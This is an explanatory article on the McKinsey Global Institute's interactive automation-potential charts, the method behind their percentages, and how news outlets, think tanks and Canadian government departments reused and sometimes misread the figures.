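# McKinsey Global Institute's interactive automation-potential tools and how others used the data

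## What the tools showed and how the percentages were made

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey and Company. Between about January 2016 and early 2017, it published interactive charts on Tableau Public, a free website for data graphics. The charts covered more than 800 occupations in the United States, and a later version covered other countries. Their main number was automation potential, the share of working time spent on activities that could be automated with technology that had already been demonstrated. Journalists, think tanks, governments and academic researchers reused the numbers, and some added dates or cut-offs that MGI had not supplied.

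Before MGI's work, the debate over automation had focused on whole occupations. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. MGI's researchers thought the occupation was the wrong unit. Most jobs combine many activities, some easy for a machine and some very hard, so a machine that takes over some of them changes the job without ending it. One of their examples was the bank teller, whose work changed when cash machines arrived.

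### Four releases in fourteen months

Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) published the first results that November in *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, an article in the firm's journal, McKinsey Quarterly. They called the findings interim and covered only the US labour market. They promised a detailed report for 2016, but it came out in January 2017.

The first interactive chart, *Automation potential and wages for US jobs*, was online by 8 January 2016. MGI plotted more than 750 occupations by wage and by the percentage of time that machines could take over. Visitors could switch job categories on and off and read the figure for a particular occupation. Construction Citizen, a building-industry trade site, reported that machines could take over as much as 40 percent of a construction labourer's work and as much as 85 percent of the work in jobs such as painting and concrete finishing.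 *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), a deck of McKinsey slides, included a similar plot, with file clerks, landscaping workers and chief executives labelled, to show that both low-wage and high-wage occupations have significant automation potential.

The second tool came with a July 2016 McKinsey Quarterly article, *Where machines could replace humans*, which invited readers to find out on Tableau Public whether a machine could do their job. This tool had a view by industry. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, wrote on his blog that September that it showed a sector's number of full-time employees, its overall automation potential, and the time spent on and automation potential of each of seven types of activity. Manufacturing, for example, had 11.8 million full-time employees and a potential of 59 percent. Finance and insurance had 5.5 million and 43 percent, and administration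 and government had 17.3 million and 38 percent.

The full report, *A future that works*, followed in January 2017 and added the country data. The McKinsey Global Institute's web page introducing it, *Harnessing automation for a future that works*, estimates that existing technology could automate about half of all paid activities in the world's workforce. The global projections drew on 46 countries, which, according to Kane, have about 80 percent of the world's workers.

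Publishers on Tableau Public can let visitors download the data behind a chart, and McKinsey advertised the 2016 tool as its "comprehensive data set". McKinsey's pages for the 2016 article and the 2017 report still link to Tableau Public, but the charts may no longer load.

### From activities to a percentage

MGI began its calculation with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and used it to divide the occupations into about 2,000 work activities. In Kane's example, a retail salesperson greets customers, answers questions about products, cleans and maintains the work area, demonstrates product features and processes sales.

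MGI then described what each activity requires in terms of 18 capabilities. One is sensory perception, four are physical (fine motor skills, gross motor skills, navigation and mobility), three are social and emotional, two concern understanding and generating natural language, and eight are cognitive, including retrieving information, recognising known patterns, logical reasoning and creativity. The standard was human performance, usually that of the median human. Chui and colleagues adjusted the required level for work in unpredictable settings.

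Chui and colleagues then asked whether "currently demonstrated" technology could reach that level. They defined this as technology that has already shown the performance and reliability needed to automate at least one of the 18 capabilities, whether in a product on sale or in a research project. It was enough that someone had shown the necessary capabilities somewhere and that engineers could adapt them, even if no machine existed for the job in question.

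Finally MGI weighted the results by working time, using data from O*NET and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In effect:

automation potential of an occupation = sum over its activities of (share of working time) × (1 if technology could do the activity, 0 if not)

The figure for an industry, or for the whole economy, is the same sum taken over all its workers. So "45 percent of activities", the phrase in most of MGI's summaries, is best read as 45 percent of time, not as 900 of the 2,000 activities passing the test.

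Outside readers cannot check the scores behind the percentages. Chui and colleagues say their own team assessed the activities and the technology. They published the list of capabilities and the resulting totals, but not the score of each activity on each capability, a grid of some 36,000 cells. A reader can see that dental hygienists have an automation potential of 13 percent, but not which activities make up the 13 or which missing capability ruled out the rest. Nor can a reader tell when a score changed. In 2015 Chui and colleagues reported that 29 percent of US work activities require a median human level of performance in sensing emotion. Kane's slides of June 2017 give a percentage of working time for each of the 18 capabilities, and none of them is 29, so MGI had either revised its scores or changed how it counted.

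For presentation, MGI sorted the 2,000 activities into seven categories and gave an average for each. The rates come from the July 2016 release.

| Category of activity | Automation potential | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work in predictable settings | 78% | packaging products, welding, preparing food |
| Processing data | 69% | running payrolls, generating invoices |
| Collecting data | 64% | gathering customer or product information |
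| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 25% | operating a crane, making hotel beds |
| Dealing with customers and other stakeholders | 20% | advising a shopper on shoes |
| Applying expertise | 18% | coding software, creating menus |
| Managing and developing people | 9% | supervising staff |

The table shows a surprisingly large gap between predictable and unpredictable physical work. McKinsey Quarterly classed even making a bed as unpredictable because each guest leaves the pillows, clothes and clutter in different places. If machines could handle unpredictable settings as easily as predictable ones, the rate for unpredictable physical work would rise from 25 to 67 percent.

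In an invented example, an assistant at a parts counter spends 30 percent of the week packing and shelving goods, 20 percent collecting data on stock and orders, and 50 percent dealing with customers. The estimate weights the rate for each activity by its share of the week: 0.3 × 78 + 0.2 × 64 + 0.5 × 20 = 23.4 + 12.8 + 10 = 46.2 percent. In a 40-hour week, technology could in principle do about 18.5 hours of the work.

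MGI instead scored each activity separately to calculate its own figures, and the activities within a category vary a good deal. For instance, Wladawsky-Berger found a rate of 94 percent for predictable physical work in accommodation and food service, compared with an average of 78 percent for the whole economy. Replacing 78 with 94 raises the same invented occupation's score to 51 percent. The category rates are good enough to show why one occupation scores higher than another, but too coarse to reproduce MGI's number for either.

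Predictable physical work takes up almost a fifth of US working time, and collecting and processing data another third. Multiplying these shares by each category's automation rate gives roughly 36 of the 45 percentage points in the national total. The other half of working time, spent dealing with customers, applying expertise, managing and doing unpredictable physical work, adds only about nine.

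### The results

Chui and colleagues summarized the US findings in three figures that nearly all later coverage repeats. Currently demonstrated technology could automate 45 percent of paid activities, at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations, and all of the activities in fewer than 5 percent of occupations.

Kane later gave the whole distribution, across 820 occupations. The last column below turns the percentages into approximate counts.

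| Automation potential | Share of occupations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 91% | 746 |
| Above 30% | 62% | 508 |
| Above 50% | 42% | 344 |
| Above 70% | 26% | 213 |
| Above 90% | 8% | 66 |
| 100% | 1% | 8 |

Sewing machine operators and sorters of agricultural products have the highest automation potential. Next come stock clerks, travel agents and watch repairers, then chemical technicians, nursing assistants and web developers, then fashion designers, chief executives and statisticians. Psychiatrists and legislators are at the bottom. Automation potential is above 40 percent in 51 percent of occupations, so the typical occupation has a large automatable share, though less than half.

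Each occupation counts once in this distribution, however many people work in it. Retail salespeople, who number in the millions, count the same as watch repairers. The 26 percent of occupations with a potential above 70 percent are therefore not 26 percent of jobs, and counting the workers in them requires employment data.

Accommodation and food service ranked first among industries in the 2016 release, at 73 percent, because almost half of its labour time goes on predictable physical work such as cooking, serving and clearing dishes. Manufacturing followed at 59 percent. Retail (53 percent), finance and insurance (43 percent) and healthcare (36 percent) were further down, and education was last at 27 percent.

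These are averages, and the figures vary widely by occupation within each industry. In manufacturing, McKinsey Quarterly put welders, cutters, solderers and brazers at 90 percent and customer-service representatives below 30 percent. In retail, the figure was 86 percent for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing staff and 47 percent for salespeople. The 27 percent for education comes mainly from the work of janitors, school cooks and administrative assistants, with little from teaching.

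Pay was also a poor predictor of how much of a job could be automated. Chui and colleagues estimated that chief executives spent more than 20 percent of their time on activities that could be automated, such as reviewing status reports and preparing staff assignments. Home health aides and landscapers earn far less, but very little of their work could be automated. According to McKinsey Quarterly, people with incomes above $200,000 a year spent about 31 percent of their time collecting and processing data.

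The figures changed slightly between releases. The US total was 45 percent in 2015 and 46 percent in the 2017 report. Manufacturing went from 59 to 60 percent and administration from 38 to 39, and the number of occupations grew from "750+" to 820. Citations of MGI that differ by a point probably draw on different releases.

The wage totals measure different things. The $2 trillion in the 2015 article is the annual US pay attached to automatable activities. The almost $2.7 trillion on the McKinsey Global Institute's web page for the 2017 report is the US pay attached to all predictable physical work and all data collection and processing, including the part that machines could not do. Those categories make up 51 percent of US activities, a number that is easy to mistake for an updated automation potential. The worldwide wage total is almost $15 trillion on the web page and $15.8 trillion in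 an updated version of the report.

### Potential and adoption

Each percentage reflects the technology that existed, in a product or a laboratory, when MGI made its assessment. The 73 percent potential for food service, for example, doesn't predict when, or whether, restaurants would install that technology. The estimates depend on the year of the assessment because technology improves. Chui and colleagues calculated how much the potential would rise with better language software, and in McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, published in November 2025, the US estimate had reached about 57 percent of work hours.

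Adoption, the actual use of automation at work, depends on more than feasibility. McKinsey Quarterly set out four further considerations:

- the cost of developing and deploying the hardware and software
- the cost and supply of labour
- benefits other than saved wages, such as higher output and fewer errors
- regulation and social acceptance

Food service had the highest automation potential of any sector, but its cooks earned about $10 an hour, so an owner who looked only at labour costs might see little reason to buy a robot. Bookkeeping was a better candidate because bookkeepers are scarcer and better paid, and automating their work takes little more than software and an ordinary computer. The obstacle in nursing was acceptance, since many patients expect human contact.

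Adoption does not determine what happens to employment. McKinsey Quarterly cited the bar-code scanners that American supermarkets installed in the 1980s. The scanners cut labour costs per store by an estimated 4.5 percent, yet the number of cashiers grew by more than 2 percent a year on average between 1980 and 2013. This single case shows that a partly automated occupation can grow, but not that other occupations will.

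The 2017 report made the distinction easier to miss because it included both the undated potential and a model of how automation might spread over the coming decades. Kane's version of the chart has four curves, showing early and late scenarios for what technology will be able to do and for what employers will adopt. From these scenarios, MGI concluded that half of today's work activities could be automated by 2055, or up to 20 years earlier or later.

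The report said that existing technology could already do about half of the world's work, and that employers might have automated about half of the world's work by around 2055. A writer who attaches the 2055 date to a percentage for existing technology, such as an occupation's score from the Tableau charts, produces a forecast that MGI never made.

### Two neighbouring estimates

Readers most often confuse MGI's measure with Frey and Osborne's probability. In *The future of employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne had machine-learning researchers label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict those labels from O*NET descriptions of the occupations, then used it to assign each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Their 47 percent is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability above 0.7. They suggested that these occupations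 could be automated over perhaps a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent and MGI's 45 percent measure different things. The first is the share of workers in occupations that might become automatable as a whole. The second is the share of working hours that could be automated across nearly every occupation, including many that no machine could take over completely. Retail salespeople, for example, have a Frey and Osborne probability of 0.92, which means the whole occupation is very likely to become computerisable. Their MGI automation potential is 47 percent, which means technology could already do a little under half of the work.

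Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn produced a third figure for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). Like MGI, they objected to treating an occupation as a single unit, but they still counted jobs. They used surveys of workers about their tasks to estimate how automatable each person's job was, and found that 9 percent of jobs across 21 countries were more than 70 percent automatable. Their result is far below Frey and Osborne's largely because people with the same job title do different things, and many in "high-risk" occupations reported tasks that are hard to automate. It is compatible with MGI's 45 percent because technology could do nearly half of all working hours even if few individual jobs exceeded the 70 percent threshold.

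## How journalists used the charts

Some journalists embedded or described MGI's own charts, others redrew the data, and a few newsrooms built new interactive tools from it. In the body of an article, journalists usually described MGI's percentages correctly, as shares of time or activities, but many headlines presented them as the chance that a reader would lose a job.

### Embedding and describing MGI's charts

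Lifehacker's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Taken Over by Robots* (January 2016) included MGI's first interactive chart. The text accurately described the chart as showing how much of each occupation could be automated. But the full headline ended with "In the Near Future", a time frame that MGI had not given. The item also opened with a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would eliminate 5.1 million jobs within five years, although MGI's chart did not forecast job losses.

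By April 2016 Visual Capitalist, a website for data graphics, had published its own page on the chart, *Charting the Automation Potential of U.S. Jobs*. It used MGI's term "automation potential" and highlighted striking comparisons. Fast food workers had an automation potential of 74 percent and commercial pilots 72 percent, while janitors were at 22 percent and chief executives at 25 percent. Visual Capitalist mislabeled one figure, writing that only 7 percent of "manual labor" could be automated. MGI's average rates for physical work were 25 percent in unpredictable settings and 78 percent in predictable ones. The 7 percent probably belonged to a single job title.

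The interactive on that page was probably MGI's own, judging by the description that Tim Ranzetta, the founder of a personal finance charity, wrote for teachers in *What Is The Automation Potential of over 750 U.S. Jobs?* (Ranzetta, 2016). Visual Capitalist had stressed that high-paying jobs were not necessarily safe, but Ranzetta told teachers that the chart clearly showed the lowest automation potential in the best-paid jobs, such as surgeons ($110 an hour, 13 percent) and orthodontists ($96 an hour, 11 percent). The link between pay and potential was weak, as MGI had noted, so a writer can find examples for either view among the more than 750 jobs.

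Fortune ran two articles on the July 2016 release within three days, and only one was independent coverage. In *Is a Machine About to Take Your Job?*, Murray (2016) reported the findings on 8 July and correctly quoted MGI's figures for time spent collecting and processing data. He left out the limits on adoption. He also left out the finding that technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations, which would have largely answered the question in his headline.

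MGI's own researchers wrote the article of 11 July, which Fortune labelled as commentary. In *These Are the Jobs Least Likely to Go to Robots*, Manyika, Chui and Miremadi (2016) began their findings by warning that employers will not automate everything they can. Mortgage brokers, for example, spend as much as 90 percent of their time processing applications and could spend more of it advising clients instead. Yet the researchers also offered their figures as indicators of which occupations were "most and least likely to go to a machine", so journalists were not alone in describing the figures as likelihoods.

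Other coverage of the same release varied considerably. In the supply-chain trade press, SCDigest's *Where the Robots are Coming* (2016) reproduced MGI's graphic and correctly described it as an estimate of time spent on tasks that current technology could automate. Lubin (2016) opened Business Insider's *This helpful chart reveals if a robot is coming for your job* by asking whether readers spent a lot of time on predictable physical work or data, which was closer to MGI's measure than the headline was.

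Digital Trends' *Not all jobs equally threatened by robotics in next decade* has the most errors. It says that "automation risk is 78 percent" for a job that involves running a machine. MGI's 78 percent was the automatable share of time spent on predictable physical activities, so for someone who does such work for a tenth of the week, it would add about 8 percentage points to the automatable share of their working time. The article also says that more than 60 percent of jobs involving data collection and processing were "in jeopardy", but MGI's rate applied to the tasks. It says the retail figure rose from 53 to 86 percent once bookkeepers were included, but 86 percent was the figure for bookkeeping and accounting staff alone. Digital Trends also added the "next decade" in the headline.

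### Redrawing the data

The earliest redrawn chart came out before MGI's first interactive. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) that November plotted McKinsey's data on wages and automation, and explained that activities were a better unit than whole jobs. It concluded that robots would replace few people but take over part of the work of many, including doctors and chief executives. The article describes the measure well, but its claim that robots would replace few people is a forecast, and MGI had assessed only the technology of the time.

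The Century Foundation, a US think tank, published an undated bar chart called *Technical Automation Capacity of U.S. Jobs*. Its title is one of the most accurate, because "technical capacity" implies neither a probability nor a date, but one axis label is confusing. The chart appears to have eleven bars, the longest at 100 percent, which fits MGI's distribution of occupations by automation potential. If the chart shows that distribution, the axis gives the share of all roles above each level. Because the label, "Share of Role (%)", uses the singular, readers could easily take it to mean part of one person's job.

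Fortune returned to the subject on 28 August 2017 with its own chart, in *Ready for a Robot Co-Worker?* (Rapp and O'Keefe, 2017). The article labelled the chart "automation potential" and was mainly about productivity, which MGI thought automation could help revive. The word "co-worker" suits a measure of partial automation, but the rest of the headline invited readers to find out how likely their job was to be automated, which the chart could not show.

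Wolfe (2017) used the country data in a Journal of Accountancy article, *The countries most likely to be affected by automation*, which listed Japan at 55 percent, India at 52, China at 51, the five big European economies at 47 and the United States at 46. She correctly labelled these as percentages of activities that available technology could do, and added that technical, economic and social factors would determine the pace. She also interviewed Miremadi, who explained that countries differ because they have different mixes of jobs, even within one industry such as manufacturing.

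The headline was still a little too strong. Low wages weaken the case for buying machines, so India's higher potential does not mean automation will affect India sooner or more than the United States. Wolfe also quoted the academic Vivek Wadhwa, who expected robots to do almost every physical job better than people "soon". She did not mention that this fitted poorly with MGI's estimate of 25 percent automation potential for physical work in unpredictable settings.

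The Canadian magazine Maclean's separated the two measures that other outlets confused. Shendruk's *Automa-nation* used a Brookfield Institute report to plot each Canadian job by its chance of automation within 10 to 20 years, on the horizontal axis, and the proportion of the job that could be automated, on the vertical axis. If plotted with their US scores of 0.92 and 47 percent, retail salespeople would be far to the right but only about halfway up. The subheading, "42% of the Canadian job market is at risk", used only the first measure, though Shendruk's text added that most jobs could not be fully automated.

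### Building new tools

TIME's *Find Out If a Robot Will Take Your Job* let readers type in an occupation and see how much of the work machines might someday do. The headline was alarming, but the subheading referred to parts of a job, and the article told most workers not to worry. It also discussed the barriers to adoption at some length, including the cost of machines and customers who prefer to deal with people.

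TIME added a ranking to MGI's percentage, which made the percentage easier to misread. In about April 2017 the Kentucky radio station WOMI tried the tool on its own profession. Its article *New Website Can Determine If A Robot Will Take Your Job* reported that a robot could do 20 percent of a radio or television announcer's job, and that such jobs were "safer than 74.1% of jobs". A low automation potential does not make a job safe, because demand for the work can fall for other reasons. The ranking also appears to count occupations rather than people, so 74.1 percent of jobs may not mean 74.1 percent of workers. WOMI then described the tool as giving the likelihood that a robot would take your job.

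The Financial Times and its Japanese owner, Nikkei, built a more ambitious tool, "Can a robot do your job?". *3 lessons in editorial collaboration from the FT and Nikkei*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, confirms that the tool used MGI's data. The English version came out on 7 April 2017 and the Japanese one on 22 April. Robin Kwong, who had the idea, wanted readers to see what the figures meant for their own work instead of just reading a global percentage.

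Readers chose a job title and then selected the tasks they actually did. Joanna Kao, one of the developers, told the journalism site Storybench that each job had 30 or 40 tasks. Letting readers select tasks partly answered the objection that people with the same title do different things. It also changed the measure, since MGI weighted activities by working time and the calculator, according to Journalism.co.uk, showed how many of the chosen tasks could be automated. A reader with four automatable tasks out of ten would get the same result whether those four took up an hour a week or most of their working week.

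Before building anything, Kao's team showed members of the public a paper list of MGI's occupations. Most people struggled to find their own jobs, which the team hadn't expected, so it regrouped the titles and rewrote the labels. When Journalism.co.uk reported on the English version, 46,000 people had opened it. Three quarters of them chose a job, and half went on to select at least one task.

Storybench's *How the Financial Times built an interactive app* also described this tool imprecisely. It had a headline about the parts of a job that "will be automated", and its introduction said the app calculated the chances that a job would be automated.

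### Shares, risks and chances

The BBC's *Will a robot take your job?* had a search box similar to TIME's but used Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it correctly told users that they would see the likelihood of automation within two decades. A reader who tried both tools would have received two different kinds of percentage in answer to almost the same question.

In May 2017, Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing the Jobs Lost to Automation* referred readers to the site's earlier MGI chart and suggested that a new graphic, based on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, told "the story more succinctly". The graphic multiplied each occupation's probability by its number of workers, so an occupation of one million people with a probability of 0.92 would lose 920,000 jobs. Frey and Osborne had estimated whether computers could do the work, not how many employers would use them, so their figures do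 not support a count of lost jobs, and MGI's support one even less.

The table compares the terms each piece used with its treatment of adoption.

| Piece | Term for the figure | Limits on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lifehacker | how much of an occupation can be automated | none |
| Visual Capitalist, 2016 | automation potential | none |
| Murray | potential for automation | none |
| Manyika and colleagues | automation potential | cost, labour supply, regulation, social acceptance |
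| Digital Trends | automation risk | cost and wages |
| TIME | how much of your work machines may someday do | cost, wages, customers' preferences |
| Rapp and O'Keefe | automation potential; "how likely" in the headline | none |
| Wolfe | percentage of activities | technical, economic and social factors |

Articles that used accurate terms did not always discuss adoption, and vice versa. Digital Trends explained why a restaurant might not buy a robot but still called the percentage a risk. Several short chart articles used the right term but left out adoption, so readers could easily mistake a technical estimate for a forecast.

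### What an occupation's score adds and hides

A searchable chart gives reporters more to write about than a national average of 45 percent. A construction news site can write about concrete finishers, and a radio station can write about announcers. Reporters can also find results that don't show in an average, such as the similar scores of pilots and fast food workers.

The scores look more precise than they are. Each job title has one score, though an announcer at a small station may also sell advertising and edit audio, while one at a national network may do neither. MGI's charts also gave no range of uncertainty. MGI rated each activity as either automatable or not, so changing the rating of an activity that takes up 15 percent of the week would move an occupation's score by 15 points. The two-point gap between pilots and fast food workers is therefore too small to mean much.

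The extreme scores deserve the most caution. Tech in Asia's *Find out how robot-proof you are in your job* (2017) used the Financial Times calculator to report that meat packers, plastering masons and ophthalmic technicians could be fully automated, and that historians, clergy and mining roof bolters could not be automated at all. The zero for historians is surprising because they spend much of their time gathering information, and MGI put the average automation potential of data collection at 64 percent. A reporter can't tell from the score alone whether the judgement behind it is sound.

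### Newer reports and newer labels

Jungco (2025), in *AI Could Automate Up to 50% of US Jobs*, repeated the older mistake of treating work hours as jobs when she reported the McKinsey Global Institute's November 2025 estimate. She did caution that half the workforce would not disappear.

On 29 September 2026 the broadcaster Scripps News published an interactive, *AI could push 11 million Americans into new careers by 2035*, based on a different kind of MGI estimate. This time both the number of workers and the date in the headline came from MGI. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) had modelled adoption and the demand for labour as well as technical potential.

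Scripps News left the uncertainty out of its headline. Ramírez and colleagues gave a range of six million to 16 million and described their figures as model outputs, not measurements of change. Scripps News' summary referred to jobs that "are disappearing", as if the projected decline were already under way. Four days later, the headline of Fortune's *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) kept MGI's "may" for the 11 million people who might need new careers, but changed "could create more jobs" to "will".

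## Regional maps made by think tanks and governments

MGI published figures for occupations, industries and countries, but not for towns or regions. Think tanks and government departments in Canada and the United States produced local figures by combining MGI's percentages with employment data. The basic procedure is a weighted average:

regional automation potential = sum over occupations (or industries) of (share of local employment × MGI's percentage)

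A hypothetical town has 50 percent of its workers in manufacturing, 30 percent in healthcare and 20 percent in education. Using MGI's US rates of 59, 36 and 27 percent for those industries, the town's automation potential is 29.5 + 10.8 + 5.4 = 45.7 percent. A second town with 10, 50 and 40 percent of its workers in the same industries would score 34.7 percent.

The 11-point gap comes entirely from the mix of industries, because the procedure assumes that a job or an industry involves the same work everywhere. A bottling plant and a workshop that finishes furniture by hand both get 59 percent. Occupation scores are less crude than industry scores, but a nurse in a remote clinic still gets the same score as one in a city hospital. The calculation does not include local wages, machinery or what employers plan to buy.

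### Moving the US scores to Canada

The Brookfield Institute, a think tank at what was then Ryerson University in Toronto, made the first Canadian estimates in June 2016. MGI's occupation scores used US job codes and Canada has its own, so Lamb (2016), in *The Talented Mr. Robot*, needed a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one system to those of another. He compared the official job descriptions and linked about 500 Canadian occupations to US ones by four rules:

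- If one Canadian occupation matched one US occupation, it took the US score.
- If a Canadian occupation matched several US occupations, it took the average of their scores.
- If a US occupation matched several Canadian ones, they all took its score.
- If the match was unclear, Lamb went through the international classification of occupations, which both countries' statistical agencies had already linked to their own codes.

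He dropped six codes, including the military ones, which had no US equivalent. He then applied the scores to employment figures from Canada's 2011 National Household Survey.

The averaging rule can change a score considerably. Suppose a Canadian occupation matches two US ones that score 90 and 40. The plain average is 65, but if three quarters of the Canadian workers do the first job, a weighted average would be 77.5. Lamb does not mention such weighting, and the data for it may not exist.

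### Two results of 42 percent

Lamb found that existing technology could do 41.9 percent of the work activities that Canadians are paid for. He also ran Frey and Osborne's probabilities through the same crosswalk and found that 41.9 percent of employed Canadians were in occupations with at least a 70 percent probability of automation. The match is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of work and the second a share of workers.

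The "42%" in the Maclean's subheading was the share of workers. A year later, the Brookfield Institute released a city map based on MGI's data. The press release, *Automation Across the Nation* (2017), was likely to cause confusion because it introduced the map with the Frey and Osborne result that nearly 42 percent of the labour force was at risk.

The correct MGI figure for comparison is much lower, with nearly 18 percent of the labour force working in occupations where technology could do at least 70 percent of the activities. (Lamb's introduction gives this as 18 percent of occupations, but his results section refers to the labour force, which fits later calculations better.) Less than one percent of jobs were fully automatable.

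### What a 70 percent threshold does

Lamb profiled four occupations on both measures. The last two columns apply the 70 percent threshold to his figures.

| Occupation | Workers, 2011 | Frey and Osborne probability | MGI automation potential | High risk on Frey and Osborne? | High risk on MGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport truck drivers | 261,775 | 79% | 69% | yes | no |
| Retail salespersons | 656,395 | 92% | 47% | yes | no |
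| Senior managers | 54,880 | 9% | 24% | no | no |
| Specialist physicians | 36,550 | 0.4% | 23% | no | no |

Truck drivers and retail salespersons together made up about 5.5 percent of Canada's workers, so they account for almost a quarter of the gap between 42 and 18 percent. On MGI's measure, retail salespersons are far below the threshold and truck drivers are one point below it. If MGI had scored truck drivers at 70, another 262,000 people would have counted as high risk. The national share would have risen by about 1.6 percentage points, but Canada's average automation potential would have risen by less than 0.02 of a point.

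MGI's scores are not accurate to a single point. Judging one minor part of a truck driver's week differently could have moved the occupation across the threshold.

The number 70 came from Frey and Osborne, who used it as a cut-off for a probability. Later researchers applied it to shares of tasks, which are a different measure. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) used it in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the United States for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They admitted that the cut-off was "mostly arbitrary". Some of their statistical tests suggested that a threshold between 75 and 85 percent would be more realistic, although in another check they found a natural break in the scores just above 70. They kept 70 because other studies used it.

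Muro and colleagues counted 36 million US jobs with an automation potential of 70 percent or above but only 7 million above 90 percent, so raising the cut-off from 70 to 90 percent would remove about 29 million jobs from the highly exposed group. Delivery drivers, at 78 percent, would count as highly exposed with a cut-off of 75 percent but not 80.

Using a threshold also makes places look more different than using averages does. In Muro and colleagues' data, the average automation potential is 39 percent in Washington, D.C. and a little over 48 percent in Stockton, California, or roughly a quarter higher. The share of jobs above the threshold is 17.7 percent in Washington and 28.7 percent in Stockton, or about 60 percent higher.

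### Finance Canada's list of towns

In mid-2018, Canada's federal finance department reused Lamb's scores in a presentation to deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run departments. It combined the scores with 2016 census data and classed an occupation as high risk if technology could do more than 70 percent of its tasks. Nationally, 17.5 percent of workers were at high risk. Hemmadi (2019), in *Canada's small towns face the highest risk of losing jobs to automation*, published the results that December in The Logic, a Canadian business news site, after an access-to-information request.

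That is very close to Lamb's 18 percent, but it isn't independent confirmation, because only the employment data had changed. Lamb had applied McKinsey's scores to Canadian occupations, although Hemmadi wrote that Lamb had applied its "methodology." For these estimates, nobody at MGI, Brookfield or the finance department had assessed what Canadian workers do.

Hemmadi's companion list, *The Canadian cities most (and least) likely to be affected by automation* (2019), used the department's figures to name the communities with the highest and lowest shares of high-risk jobs in most provinces. Brooks, Alberta, had the largest share, at 27.4 percent, followed by Lachute, Quebec, at 27.2 percent. Ottawa had the smallest, at 11.5 percent. Winnipeg had the smallest share in Manitoba, but its 17.7 percent was slightly above the national figure.

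The rankings were not very stable. That April, the Canadian Press had reported an earlier version of the calculations in *From Hawkesbury to Estevan, documents show towns to be hit hardest* (Lethbridge News Now, 2019). That version listed Estevan in Saskatchewan and Quesnel in British Columbia as the most exposed communities in their provinces. In the updated version that Hemmadi received, two of the nine named towns were different, with Lloydminster and Williams Lake replacing Estevan and Quesnel respectively.

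Anna Arneson, a spokesperson for the finance department, told Hemmadi that the estimates were "highly uncertain" and did not account for new jobs that innovation might create. She said they did not represent "definitive conclusions about particular cities or towns" and were meant to show how the share of high-risk occupations varies between regions. This is a sensible reading of the data, but it fits poorly with a presentation that singled out towns by name. Hemmadi reported her caveats, but his headline was about small towns losing jobs.

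The presentation also argued that small towns would find it harder to adapt, because their workforces are less educated and their economies less varied. This argument does not depend on MGI's percentages. Lamb made the same point to Hemmadi, saying that a worker laid off by the main employer in Fort McMurray has few other places to apply, while one in Toronto has many.

Much besides automation has affected employment in Hawkesbury, the most exposed town in Ontario at 24.8 percent. Steelworkers there told the Canadian Press that a warehouse had cut 100 jobs when it automated about three years earlier. But they attributed only about a third of the manufacturing jobs lost in the town over 30 years to technology, and the latest layoffs at a nearby steel mill resulted mostly from US tariffs.

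### Brookfield's city map and the 7.7 million jobs

Brookfield's June 2017 map used industries instead of occupations. In *Automation Across the Nation*, Lamb and Lo (2017) took the Canadian industry figures that MGI had by then published and applied them to employment in every Canadian city and most larger towns. They cited the Tableau Public workbook among their sources. They found that 46 percent of Canadian work activities could be automated, with industries ranging from 30 percent in education to 69 percent in accommodation and food services.

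Lamb had found 42 percent a year earlier. Both studies used the 2011 survey, so the four-point increase came from the change in scores and method, not from a change in Canadian work.

The differences between places were small. Petawawa, Ontario, was lowest at 43 percent, and Ingersoll, also in Ontario, was highest at just over 50 percent. Lamb and Lo said the range was narrow because technology can now do some of the work in every industry and most towns have a fairly similar mix of industries. Their map makes the differences look larger because it colours each place by its ratio to the national average, in steps equal to about three quarters of a percentage point.

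Lamb and Lo warned that their method assumes each industry has the same mix of occupations in every city, which may not hold in places like Kitchener-Waterloo. Advanced manufacturers there may employ more highly skilled people than factories elsewhere, which would make the area less susceptible to automation than the map shows. If a fifth of a city's workers are in manufacturing, and the true rate for its factories is 51 percent instead of 61, the city's score should be two points lower, a difference of more than a quarter of the whole range between Petawawa and Ingersoll.

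Canmore, a tourist town in Alberta, illustrates the same problem. Nearly 15 percent of its labour force works in accommodation and food services, more than twice the national rate, which would greatly raise its exposure if it were scored by industry. Yet the finance department, using occupations, found Canmore to be the least exposed community in the province. Petawawa's low score is doubtful for another reason. More than half of its workers are in public administration, many of them at a military base, so soldiers are scored as if their work were as automatable as the average public servant's. Lamb had left soldiers out of the 2016 study because he had no score for them.

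Lamb and Lo also wrote that 46 percent of activities was "equivalent to 7.7 million jobs". They multiplied the number of employees in each industry by its automation potential and added the results. An industry with 1,000 employees and a potential of 61 percent therefore contributes 610 job equivalents, even if none of those jobs could be fully automated. They noted in a footnote that the figure was not a count of automatable jobs, since the activities are spread across many occupations. Lamb's 2016 estimate of fully automatable Canadian jobs was much lower, at fewer than 170,000.

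Few readers of the news coverage would have seen the footnote. BetaKit's *Smaller Canadian towns most likely to be impacted by automation* repeated Lamb and Lo's phrase "equivalent to 7.7 million jobs". Business Chief's *Which Canadian cities and industries are most at risk from automation?* said more strongly, and without explanation, that automation "could replace the equivalent of 7.7 million jobs".

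HuffPost Canada (2017) used almost the same sentence but explained that 7.7 million people would not simply lose their jobs, because automation usually replaces only parts of a job. This is the best account of the number in the coverage, although the article then mistakenly described 42.5 percent of Petawawa's "jobs" as vulnerable. It also said that partial automation still reduces demand for the affected workers. That is often true but not always, since the number of cashiers grew after bar-code scanners arrived.

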